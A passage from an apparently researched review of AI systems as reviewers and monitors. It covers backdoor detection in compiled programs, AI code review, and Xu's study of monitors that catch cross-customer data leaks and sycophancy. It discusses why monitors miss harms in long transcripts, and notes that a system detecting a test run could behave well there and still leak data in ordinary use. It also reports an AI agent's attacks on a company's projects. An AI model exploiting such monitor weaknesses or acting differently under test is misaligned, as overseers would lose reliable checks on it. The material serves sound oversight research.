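| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (extra-high effort) | OpenAI | December 2025 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 49% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro shares the top score of 49%. The differences among the leaders mean little, because only some of the 33 tasks involve finding a backdoor. The newest model listed is GPT-5.4, so the ranking is out of date and lacks results for models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.

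Models score much higher when they reason longer. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 9% without the extra-high effort setting and 46% with it, and GPT-5.4 rose from 2% to 18%. Many of the misses at lower settings therefore probably came from stopping the search too early.

Across all models, the agents also falsely reported backdoors in 28% of the checks on clean programs. In one check, Gemini 3 Pro claimed that an ordinary setting for stored data let an attacker run commands, but the source code shows that the program reads the setting as a number and never runs it.

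False alarm rates varied widely between models and between programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised false alarms on 17% of its checks of clean programs, while GPT-5.2 Codex, at extra-high effort, raised none. In Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative*, 14 of 15 models passed every check of the clean load balancer, so most of the false alarms must have come from other clean programs.

Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% for practical use, since nearly all software is safe. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one in 350 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports would be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex raised no false alarms, but that doesn't show whether it meets the standard, because a model with a true rate of about 3% could raise none even on 100 clean programs.

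The team included Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains, and it judged that a skilled person could spot these backdoors fairly easily. But it didn't test any people, so there is no human score to compare with the 49%. The results also depend on the tools: the free tools failed completely on programs written in the language Go, and the researchers left those programs out.

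The developer with the 3,000-line importer has a much easier job than these agents in one respect, because the source code is available, with its names and comments intact.

### A backdoor found and a backdoor explained away

Grabowski and colleagues describe two runs in detail. In one, they had altered the web server so that an outsider could run commands on the machine. Claude Opus 4.5 first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found none. It then searched the program's 26 libraries (separate files of code that the program uses) and still found nothing. Finally, it listed the operating-system functions that each library relied on and found that one library could run shell commands.

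The agent noted that this could have an innocent explanation. It looked up which function ran the commands, translated it into readable code and saw that the commands came from incoming web requests. Finally, it checked that the main program used the function. The whole search took less than five minutes.

In the other run, the researchers added seven lines to the address server that let anyone on the network do much the same thing. They call this backdoor "embarrassingly obvious". Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger model, soon noticed that the program could run shell commands and traced this to the right function. But the address server also has a legitimate feature that runs a script when it hands out an address, and the agent assumed this was the code it had found. It moved on to other functions without checking where the command came from, and never returned to this one.

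Opus 4.5 had some help from the suspicious function's name, which had survived compilation and which the agent cited as a reason for concern. The web server's library also had no well-known reason to run commands, whereas the address server did. One run of each kind is too few to tell how much these differences mattered. But Opus 4.5 kept reading until it knew who controlled the command, while Opus 4.6 stopped once it had a plausible explanation.

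In the address-server run, the agent had the harmful lines in front of it but failed to recognise the danger. Most reviewers of the holiday program in Braz and colleagues' experiment likewise did not notice that a quantity check was missing, although the code was on their screens.

Other agents never looked in the right place for the backdoors, which were often only a dozen lines long. A person would probably start with the code that handles outside input, because an attacker has to get in there. The agents often opened functions at random or searched for obvious keywords, and when this didn't work, they frequently gave up or invented an answer.

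Agents also ran out of space in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Everything an agent reads or writes during a task uses some of that space. Some agents fixated on legitimate libraries and filled the entire window with harmless code while the backdoor was elsewhere. Agents reached the same limit in *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests them in increasingly large environments. When the material no longer fit, the software cut the oldest part, and the agents had to take further steps to look it up again.

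These failures need different remedies. More time or a better search order can help an agent that never opened the function, but wouldn't have helped Opus 4.6, which needed to trace the command to its source. An agent that fills its context window with libraries needs a smaller task, perhaps one library at a time.

Grabowski and colleagues don't count how often each failure occurred, but a later test made a similar count for ordinary source code. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave AI reviewers 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer flagged a file that held the vulnerability but described the wrong problem. Reviewers rarely failed to reach the right file, because the diff nearly always included it. Reviewers given a diff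 can therefore skip much of the searching that BinaryAudit's agents had to do, and their main difficulty is recognizing the flaw.

A warning in the right file is only weak evidence that a flaw is present. The AI reviewers also examined versions of the same changes in which the flaw had been repaired, and in about three quarters of those reviews they still reported something in the files where the flaw had been. If the warning gives the wrong explanation, a person who investigates it may well conclude that the code is fine.

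### Why long inputs are hard for a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly ten tokens a line, the importer is about 30,000 tokens. Several current models can take in a million, so the importer fits easily. Making good use of all the text is harder for a model than taking it in.

Models of this kind relate each token to the others through a mechanism called attention. At each step, the model gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose that one token matters and that the model scores it *r* times as highly as each of the other tokens. In a text of *n* tokens, the weight on the important one is

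$$w = \frac{r}{r + (n-1)}$$

If *r* is 1,000, the important token gets half the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, about 3% in the importer and 0.2% in a text of 500,000 tokens. These figures are only an illustration, because a real model repeats this step many times and can learn to score important tokens far more highly. But they show how harmless text can reduce the weight on an important token, even when all the text fits in the model's context window.

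*Key Challenges in Context Management* summarises an explanation from Anthropic's engineers, who add that models see fewer very long texts in training. They expect performance to decline gradually with length, without a sudden failure.

Models tend to use information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle, a tendency named after the 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*. Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) reported that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. *General Decision Models* (2026) still found the weakness in the middle in all three models it tested. In two of its three tests, the inputs were at most 16,000 tokens long.

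Today's best models have largely solved the simplest version of the problem, finding a stated fact in a long text. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models inputs of 512,000 tokens and found that they did almost perfectly on such tasks. The models did much worse at state tracking, which means working out the result of a long series of changes. One task was to follow balls under cups as the cups were swapped. Each swap is easy to follow, but missing one can make the final answer wrong. On this and two similar tasks, the models often did no better than a simple guessing strategy.

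Looking for a backdoor involves both abilities. Spotting that a program can run shell commands is close to finding a stated fact, and Opus 4.6 did it easily. Working out who controls the command can mean following a value through many functions, which is more like following the balls. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code for their tasks, but an agent with tools can have a program do the tracking. This kind of tracking is therefore probably easier for agents like those in BinaryAudit than the results suggest.

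Length also matters more when the question is harder. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models on artificial inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several leading models did quite well on the easier questions, but all did far worse as the questions became harder. Good results on simple searches are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will find a subtle backdoor.

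A long input can cause false alarms as well as misses. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model was less accurate at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers to questions about things that weren't in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. Gemini 3 Pro's imaginary finding was the same sort of mistake, although the models in this study were answering questions about documents, not searching for backdoors.

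Giving the model less to read can help a great deal. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three small models on the same evidence, both inside a long text and on its own. Their use of the evidence fell sharply as the text grew to 32,000 tokens, but two of them used nearly all of it when they received it alone. But somebody has to select the evidence, and nobody knows beforehand which lines of an unfamiliar program contain the backdoor.

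Monitors that read agents' transcripts have the same weakness, and these transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, far more than most tests of monitors have used. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) found that leading models missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. Checking repeatedly during the session and reminding the monitor what to look for recovered part of the loss. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which used sessions of 2 to 64 turns, found that the loss also differs greatly between models, so testing a monitor on short sessions can't establish how well it will do on long ones.

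Code reviewers face a similar problem when the relevant evidence builds up over a project's history. *PRWeaver* (2026), which tests AI code reviewers on 208 planted attacks, calls for reviewers that look up, connect and keep track of security-relevant evidence as the project changes.

### AI reviewers and the size of a change

AI reviewers of ordinary code have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewers could explore the project but weren't told that there was a bug to find. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97 per review.

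Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two leaders in BinaryAudit and only about five months older than Opus 5, scored 47.7% on the same test. BinaryAudit's scores probably understate what the newest models can do, although reading compiled programs is a different skill, and progress on this test may not carry over to it.

Human reviewers had missed about half of the 1,000 bugs, and these were found only after the project had accepted the change. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of them, compared with 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in time. The bugs Opus 5 misses therefore overlap only partly with the ones people miss. The researchers calculated that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of all 1,000.

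That combined figure holds only if people review just as carefully when they have an AI reviewer. The researchers cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found. The radiologists in Dratsch's study often went along with wrong suggestions, which is another reason to doubt that the two sets of findings could simply be added together.

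Bugs were harder to find in larger changes. Each increase of one standard deviation in the size of a change, measured on a logarithmic scale, lowered the odds of detection by about 41%. A reviewer that finds 72% of bugs would then find about 60%. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff itself as for bugs that required knowledge of other code. On one large company's private projects, where visible bugs were less common, performance fell by as much as 25.5%.

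In their study of vulnerabilities, Yang, Yang and colleagues found little or no connection between detection and the size of a change. Detection depended more on how many files a person would need to read to understand the flaw. AI reviewers found about seven in ten flaws that involved a single file, but fewer than four in ten of those that involved five or more. The study covered changes of up to 2,000 lines in at most 30 files, so size could still have a stronger effect in larger changes. The importer, with 3,000 lines in 40 files, would have been too large to include.

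The importer's other 2,999 lines may do little to hide the harmful line from a good AI reviewer if that line is visibly wrong on its own. A line that is harmful only in combination with code in several other files is harder to catch, and a shorter diff wouldn't solve that.

Two other tests from 2026 found much worse results, but each has a flaw that limits what it shows about the effect of code size. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models, several of them small, and measured their F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate and have a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.80 on small diffs but at most 0.07 on diffs of more than 50 lines. However, the test mixed invented samples with real pull requests about 20 times as large, so much of the drop could come from other things that make real code harder to review.

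*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that eight models identified only 15% to 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. All eight did worse when given more information about the surrounding code, which Kumar attributes to the models' attention being spread too thin. But the shortest version had about 2,000 tokens and the longest only about 2,500, so length is very unlikely to explain the drop, though the kind of material added might. The scores are also low partly because models got credit only for raising the same issues as the human reviewers, whose comments are often matters of taste.

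The table shows the best result in each test that reports a detection rate. The tasks differ too much between tests to rank the models against one another.

| Test | What the AI had to find | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Grabowski and colleagues, February 2026 | Planted backdoors in compiled programs | 49% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Kumar, March 2026 | Issues that human reviewers had raised | 31% |
| Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026 | Bugs that people confirmed and fixed | 71.9% (Claude Opus 5) |
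| Yang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026 | Accidental vulnerabilities, with the right explanation | 78.1% (Grok 4.6) |

The two October tests don't measure false alarms. An AI reviewer's other comments may be mistaken, or they may point out real problems that nobody had recorded. In the vulnerability test, the eight models together missed 23 of the 265 flaws, so running several models doesn't guarantee finding every flaw.

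Special security software had mixed effects there. One OpenAI model found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the vulnerabilities when it ran in the company's security tool instead of its ordinary coding tool, mostly because of cases where it reported nothing. Anthropic's security tool raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, but it cost about ten times as much and produced many more findings for someone to read.

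*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes a team of AI agents that search a pull request for bugs, check one another's findings and rank them. The system assigns more agents to larger changes. In Anthropic's own use, it reported issues on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

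The system finds many issues in large changes, but these figures don't measure what share of the bugs it finds. It found fewer issues per line in large changes than in small ones. An average of 0.5 issues in under 50 lines is more than 10 per 1,000 lines, while 7.5 issues in over 1,000 lines is fewer than 7.5 per 1,000. The system may have missed more in the large changes, or they may have contained more routine code with fewer bugs. The 1% figure is also a lower limit on mistakes, since a busy engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

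Choosing which parts of a large diff deserve attention before reviewing them can make the review manageable. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a tool that does this. On 298 diffs, it scored 3.3 times as high as a basic AI reviewer at locating defects and used about a fifth as many tokens. Human reviewers could also use its selection to decide what to read, but they may stop reading everything else, and then no human would read a line that looks harmless to the tool.

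### AI analysis in everyday use

VirusTotal, a Google service that checks uploaded files for malicious software, has used an AI system called Code Insight to analyse compiled programs. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that VirusTotal received 9,981 previously unseen programs for Apple devices on 18 October 2025. Code Insight examined them all without access to the antivirus results and flagged 164 as malicious, while more than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67.

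Some of the differences clearly favoured the AI. Microsoft's engine had flagged thirty harmless programs, and Microsoft corrected the mistake after hearing about it. Code Insight also caught several pieces of real malware that no engine had detected. One was an add-on for a photo app that unlocked paid features but also showed a fake login screen to steal passwords. Like the importer, it did something its user wanted along with something harmful, but it was more suspicious to begin with because its whole purpose was to tamper with another company's app.

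Many of the nearly 100 programs that only Code Insight flagged were software such as adware and piracy tools, which people may or may not count as malicious. At least one flag was wrong, because the program was a legitimate component of a programming tool. Code Insight described its behaviour correctly but lacked the information needed to tell that it was normal for that product. Opus 4.6, which also lacked information about what the program it was examining was supposed to do, made the opposite mistake in BinaryAudit by treating an abnormal command as part of a normal feature.

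Even if all 164 flags had been wrong, Code Insight would have raised false alarms on only about 1.6% of the files, compared with 28% in BinaryAudit. The two tasks differ, and BinaryAudit's instructions to look for a backdoor may have encouraged agents to report one. At a rate of 1.6%, VirusTotal, which receives more than two million files a day, would still have over 30,000 flags to deal with daily.

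The exercise can't provide a detection rate because the manual checks that Quintero and colleagues describe concern programs on which Code Insight and the antivirus engines disagreed. If both missed a well-made backdoor, the program containing it was counted among the thousands of clean files.

Code Insight handles large programs by reading only part of each one. Other software first extracts the parts likely to be most informative, such as the places where the program starts, the outside functions it uses and summaries of selected functions. The model then reads this extract in a single pass. This keeps harmless code from filling the context window, which caused some of BinaryAudit's agents to fail, and makes it practical to check every file. But the model can't find a backdoor if the extract leaves out the function that contains it. Quintero and colleagues present the system as a quick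 first check that complements other methods.

The software company Datadog uses AI to look for malicious changes in its own code. The company receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to its *BewAIre* (2026), and wants to direct its tired reviewers to those that need human judgement. Datadog's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) reports that the system detected two attacks by an AI agent on the company's public projects in early 2026. The system checks every pull request, so it doesn't rely on a bystander spotting a malicious one, as happened in July.

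In an earlier test, the system caught every malicious change that Datadog had collected from known attacks on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. People had already noticed all of those attacks, so they were probably easier to recognise than a backdoor that looks like an ordinary bug. The first version gave a model the diff and asked for a verdict. Datadog found that large diffs were one of its limits, and has since given the model tools to investigate a change step by step.

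## One wrong value in an otherwise correct reply

A reviewer can work out what a backdoor does by reading the code closely enough, but close reading won't reveal a wrong address in an email or a wrong account number on an invoice, because the wrong value looks just like a right one.

In November 2026, a Meta employee was using the company's AI agent, Muse, to get weather and tide information for fishing. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), the agent added a message to its usual updates that gave his balances at two banks as $2,722.58 and $5,899.57. He had never told Muse about a bank account, and he feared it was sending him someone else's details.

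Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, reports the reply of a member of Meta's AI team, who thought the agent had made such figures up because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Ma treats this explanation as confirmed, but according to a Japanese summary of the story, 男子ハック's *Meta「Muse」で情報漏洩の懸念。他人のものに見える口座残高を通知か* (2026), Reuters could not establish whether Muse had sent anyone's real data.

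The employee knew something was wrong because he had never given Muse any bank details. But he couldn't tell from the message alone whether the balances were invented or belonged to another user. To find out, someone would have to check what data the agent had received.

A customer of the accounting company Sage had more information to check a reply against. Landymore's *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records* cites a source who said the customer had asked Sage's AI assistant for recent invoices and received other customers' data mixed with their own. People tend to recognise their own invoices, so the customer could compare the reply with what they remembered. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours but denied that it had exposed any invoices.

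An automated monitor has no such memory unless someone supplies it. Xin Xu's *The Oversight Gap* (September 2026) tests how well AI monitors spot another customer's data in a reply and what they need in order to spot it.

### Why reading is not enough

In Xu's main experiments, one AI service handles many customers. A customer asks for a detail from their own record, and the reply states a value. Before the service releases the reply, a monitor must approve it or block it as a leak from another customer's record.

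Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant which delivery address it has for her, and it replies "14 Mill Lane". That may be her address, or it may belong to the customer whose order the assistant handled a minute earlier. Either way, the reply answers the question with a real address in the right format.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent loads one user's account balance and then mentions it to another user. The same sentence would be a correct reply to the first user, so only the recipient's identity makes it a privacy violation.

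To keep accidental clues out of the replies, Xu drew both the customer's own value and the other customer's value at random from the same pool of four. Any address was therefore as likely to appear in a clean reply as in a leak.

### A limit on any monitor's accuracy

Xu's central result is a limit on how well any monitor can do with a given body of evidence. Let *P*₀ be the probability distribution of what the monitor receives when the reply is clean, and *P*₁ the distribution when it contains a leak. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event *B*:

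$$TV = \max_B |P_1(B) - P_0(B)|$$

TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The limit is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{TV}{2}$$

The proof is short. However a monitor reaches its verdicts, it ends up blocking some set *B* of possible inputs and approving the rest. Its detection rate is then *P*₁(*B*), the probability that a leak falls in that set, and its false-alarm rate is *P*₀(*B*). Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean replies passed:

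$$\frac{P_1(B) + 1 - P_0(B)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P_1(B) - P_0(B)}{2}$$

By definition, *P*₁(*B*) − *P*₀(*B*) is at most TV, which gives the limit. A randomized monitor is an average of deterministic ones, so it can't do better than the best of them. Given both distributions, a monitor can reach the limit by blocking every input that is more likely under a leak than under a clean reply.

In the shop, TV is 0 if every leak states a plausible address from the same pool as clean replies. If 20% of leaks give a phone number instead of an address, and clean replies never do, the largest difference between the distributions is the 20% chance of a phone number, so TV is 0.2. If every leak gives a phone number, TV is 1.

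| TV | Leaks that give a phone number | Detection rate when blocking only phone numbers | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | All | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A monitor must also block plausible addresses to catch more than 20% of the leaks in the middle row. If it blocks half of those addresses, it catches 60% of the leaks but also blocks 50% of the clean replies, so its balanced accuracy falls to 55%.

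When TV is 0, the detection rate always equals the false-alarm rate, so precision equals the prevalence, *p*. If one reply in 1,000 contains a leak, one blocked reply in 1,000 will too, and the company learns nothing from the monitor's flags.

The limit applies equally to people, better AI models and groups of reviewers. Three independent reviewers are more likely than one to notice a missing check in a program, because they can find the evidence in the code. But extra reviewers don't help with an address like "14 Mill Lane", because reading it gives none of them any evidence of whose address it is.

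Much the same reasoning supports Thomas and Francillon's view of deniable backdoors, although with a backdoor a good reviewer may still see that the line of code is dangerous.

Giving the monitor more evidence can raise the limit. Suppose the monitor also receives the address stored in the customer's record. That address matches the one in the reply whenever the reply is clean and differs from it in every leak that matters, so TV rises from 0 to 1 even though the reply hasn't changed.

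### Mismatches in plain sight

The limit shows only what the best possible monitor could do, so Xu also measured how close real monitors came to it, varying how conspicuous the leaks were. At TV = 1, every leaked value was the wrong kind of answer to the question, like the phone number given as an address.

Nine AI monitors averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy on these conspicuous leaks, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the value was in the pool for the requested detail.

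The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI monitors, because the program had the list of valid values and they didn't. But they hardly needed the list to recognize that a phone number isn't an address. Xu tested this by adding a short instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the requested detail. The average rose from 58.9% to 83.8% across the seven models tested with and without this instruction.

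The same instruction made little difference when TV was 0: the average went from 50.3% to 49.2%. No instruction could have helped in that case, so a large improvement would have meant that Xu's records contained a hidden clue.

Most of the shortfall therefore came from monitors not making a check they could have made. People in Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment improved similarly when they reviewed for security. Xu's instruction was more specific because it named the comparison to make, but the monitors still fell 16.2 points short of a perfect score, and Xu does not explain why.

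Some of the more capable models did worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time. Such a monitor scores about 50% whether it approves or blocks everything, but the practical consequences are very different. Xu found both patterns in a related test where the replies contained no usable evidence. Llama-8B, a small model, approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean replies. The monitors could also answer that they were unable to verify the reply, which was the only correct answer, but they chose it 12.6% of the time.

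*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that 12 AI judges tended to rate single responses generously when they had nothing to compare them with. Most responses look good in isolation. In Xu's test, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards disapproval instead, perhaps because Xu had told the monitors that their job was to protect privacy.

Readers can't always see the difference when TV is high. Xu built another set of leaks with a TV of 1 in which every value was of the right kind, and the distributions differed only in which of those values appeared. Someone who knew both distributions could have separated the leaks perfectly. The AI monitors averaged 49.8%, and the 20-line program fell to 50% because every value was on its list.

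### A reference and a rule for using it

Xu then returned to plausible values, where reading alone is hopeless, and tried several ways of giving the monitor something to compare.

One way to catch a wrong value is to run the same request again after changing the other customers' data. The customer's own address hasn't changed, so a correct reply should still give 14 Mill Lane. If the second reply gives 9 Station Road, it must have depended on another customer's record. Another way is to give the monitor the true value from the customer's record. Xu tested both with and without a rule telling the monitor to compare the values and block the reply if they differed.

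| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 50.5% | 50.4%, comparing with an imagined second run |
| Replies from two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One reply and the stored true value | 68.2% | 100% |

All six models tested with the stored value had an average balanced accuracy of 100% when they were also given the rule. Without the rule, their averages ranged from 49% to 89%, so at least one monitor did no better than guessing even though it had the correct value.

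Other research suggests that a reference on its own often helps only modestly. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 AI judges of written answers agreed with one another 76.6% of the time without a reference answer and 81.4% with one. Judges can share a mistake, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. In the same paper, using five references instead of one raised average accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3%.

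AI judges sometimes ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked models to grade replies against them. The grading became much less reliable, because the models relied on what they had learned in training. That can't explain the low scores in Xu's test, where the customer's address was invented and the models couldn't have learned it. But it could matter when a monitor checks a payment or a link against a company's own records and those records conflict with what the monitor learned in training.

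The imagined second run failed for a simpler reason. Xu asked the monitors to predict what another run would produce and apply the rule to their prediction. In 62% of cases they repeated the value they had seen, and then nearly always approved the reply. When they invented a different value, they followed the rule and blocked the reply only 15% of the time. They had some reason to ignore a difference they had made up themselves. Their predictions matched the real second run in 1.2% of cases, compared with 25% for a random guess among four values.

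A real second run can also miss a leak by chance. With four possible addresses, another customer's new address has a one in four chance of matching the old one, which would make the two replies agree. A perfect comparison of two runs would catch 75% of leaks with no false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. Four runs would catch about 98%, a balanced accuracy of about 99%. In a separate test where such matches could occur, the monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four, close to the calculated values.

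Detecting the effect of other customers' data takes many more runs if those data affect the reply only occasionally. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is how much those data change the probability of a given reply. Detecting a change of ten percentage points takes on the order of 100 runs, and detecting a change of one point takes on the order of 10,000.

When the true value is available, a company may not need an AI monitor, because ordinary software can compare two addresses perfectly and at almost no cost. A model is more useful when the reply rewords the value or mentions it in the middle of a long paragraph. The company can also often check who owns a value before the agent writes anything. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which agents leaked data because a search of a shared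 memory returned another user's entries. Keeping each user's entries separate stopped these leaks, and so did checking who owned each entry the search returned.

Xu's results separate the need for evidence from the need for a procedure for using it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes a related distinction for monitors that read an agent's reasoning, between error from misunderstanding how the reasoning relates to the output and error from misjudging the output itself. In both frameworks, a more capable monitor may fix only part of the problem.

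### Choosing what to compare

Two runs of a language model rarely produce identical text, so a monitor that literally followed a rule to block the reply after any difference would block nearly every reply, including harmless ones. When Xu gave seven models this rule, six ignored changes in wording and compared the values. The seventh, Qwen-72B, applied the rule as written and scored 55%, so a company can't count on its monitor to correct a bad rule.

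Xu's better rule compared only the value the customer had asked for. But a reply can also contain a wrong value that she didn't ask for. For example, if she asks for her address and the assistant also mentions her last order, the address may be hers and the order somebody else's. Xu tested a narrow comparison, limited to the requested value, against a broad one that also covered the rest of the reply.

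| Comparison | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught elsewhere in the reply | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Suppose 10,000 replies include ten leaks, five in the requested value and five elsewhere. The narrow comparison would catch about five leaks and flag about 90 clean replies. The broad comparison would catch nine or ten leaks but flag about 7,600 clean replies, too many to review by hand.

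GPT-4o came closest to a compromise because it did not apply the broad rule literally. It flagged 6% of clean replies but caught only 40% of the leaks outside the requested value.

Xu's mathematics suggests that better wording won't remove the conflict. Suppose a reply has *m* details, a leak is equally likely to be in any of them, and each detail has a probability *q* of changing harmlessly between runs. A monitor compares *s* of the details and blocks the reply if any of them differ. If the harmless changes are independent, a clean reply passes with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. A leaking reply escapes only if the leak is outside the compared details, which has probability 1 − *s*/*m*, and none of the compared details happens to change. Averaging the detection rate with the share of clean replies passed gives

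$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{s}{m}(1-q)^s\right)$$

For a reply with 20 details, the formula gives these results:

| Details compared | Each detail changes harmlessly 10% of the time | Each detail changes harmlessly 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 90.9% |

Comparing every detail works well when the details are stable, but no choice of details works well when they often change by themselves. A company would therefore probably gain more from making the agent's replies consistent, for example by having it fill in a fixed form, than from searching for the best details to check. This analysis assumes that details change independently, which is a simplification because rewriting one sentence can change several at once.

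### Longer sessions

In most of Xu's tests, the monitor read a single question and answer. Xu also built longer sessions of 2 to 64 turns, in which an agent used tools and received results, the customer's request came in the middle, and the work then continued.

Monitors that received one session and no reference stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. They were already performing at chance, so extra text couldn't make them worse.

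With two real runs and the comparison rule, the average declined smoothly as sessions grew, reaching 86.3% at 16 turns. Only two of the seven models got worse, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns and ended barely above chance. The other five stayed level or improved by up to nine points.

Nothing in the short tests indicated which two models would fail. The requested value was still in the text for all seven models, so the failures seem to come from the general weakness some models have with long inputs, not from missing evidence.

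### Flattery and a real software fault

Xu repeated the experiment with a different problem, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. When a model agrees with a user's opinion, a reader can't tell from that one reply whether it would also have agreed with the opposite opinion. Running the model again with a user who holds the opposite view can reveal this.

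Monitors again scored close to 50% with one reply or an imagined second run. With a real second run and the rule, they averaged 83.9%, but the results varied much more than for leaks. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, stayed at 50%. GPT-4o fell from 99% without the rule to 89% with it. A comparison that works for leaked data may therefore need retesting before anyone uses it on another problem.

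Xu also tested leaks caused by a real bug in the software of a production AI server. The server reused stored work from earlier requests and could confuse one customer's data with another's. On these leaks, monitors scored 51.0% with one reply, 63.5% with two runs and 92.6% with two runs and the rule. These scores are close to those for invented leaks, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on how Xu generated the leaks. The customers' details were still artificial, though.

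### A mistake in the first version of the test

Reviewers also approved a flawed set of values in Xu's own research. For the first version of the test, Xu wrote one pair of values by hand for each of 40 kinds of detail. Two leading AI models reviewed all 40 pairs and found nothing that would let a monitor recognise a leak from the reply alone.

A count showed that they were wrong. In 25 of the 28 pairs with a natural order, the other customer's value was larger, higher-ranking or later. A random order would produce a split that lopsided about once in 37,000 times. A monitor could therefore do better than chance by blocking high values, even if it knew nothing about the customer.

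Each pair looked reasonable, and the bias appeared only when Xu counted across pairs. When Xu replaced the hand-written pairs with random draws, several earlier findings no longer held. Monitors given the stored value but no rule had scored 90% on the hand-written pairs, but their average fell to 68.2% because many had been relying on the size of the value instead of the reference. Reasoning had also appeared to make monitors worse, and that result reversed.

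Xu reports these failures openly, which makes the corrected results easier to trust. But Xu is the paper's only author, and no other team appears to have repeated the experiments. The models include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind those now in use. In the verdict-only tests, Xu also limited the monitors' answers to 40 tokens, which left almost no room for written reasoning. Current models that can reason at length would probably catch far more of the visible mismatches. They might also compare a reply with a stored value without a rule requiring it. The limit for plausible values would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the model.

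Changing the prompt might matter as much as changing the model, since one short instruction closed 61% of the gap on visible mismatches. Xu tried few wordings, so the exact averages are less reliable than the large differences between results with and without a reference.

The leaks in these tests were also accidental faults that nobody was trying to hide from the monitor. Xu's method assumes that the company can rerun the request with other customers' data changed. This is easy enough for a question about an address, but an agent that sends emails or makes payments would need an isolated copy of its environment for the second run. If the system can detect that this run is a test, it may behave correctly during it and still leak data in ordinary use.

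## An added recipient, a link and an invented package name

A monitor needs the customer's own record to tell whether a delivery address is right. Some harmful elements are easier to check because one list can cover many users. An email recipient, a web domain and a software package name are all short fields that ordinary software can check against a list of permitted values. The difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list and what to do about everything else.

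### An email connector with an extra recipient

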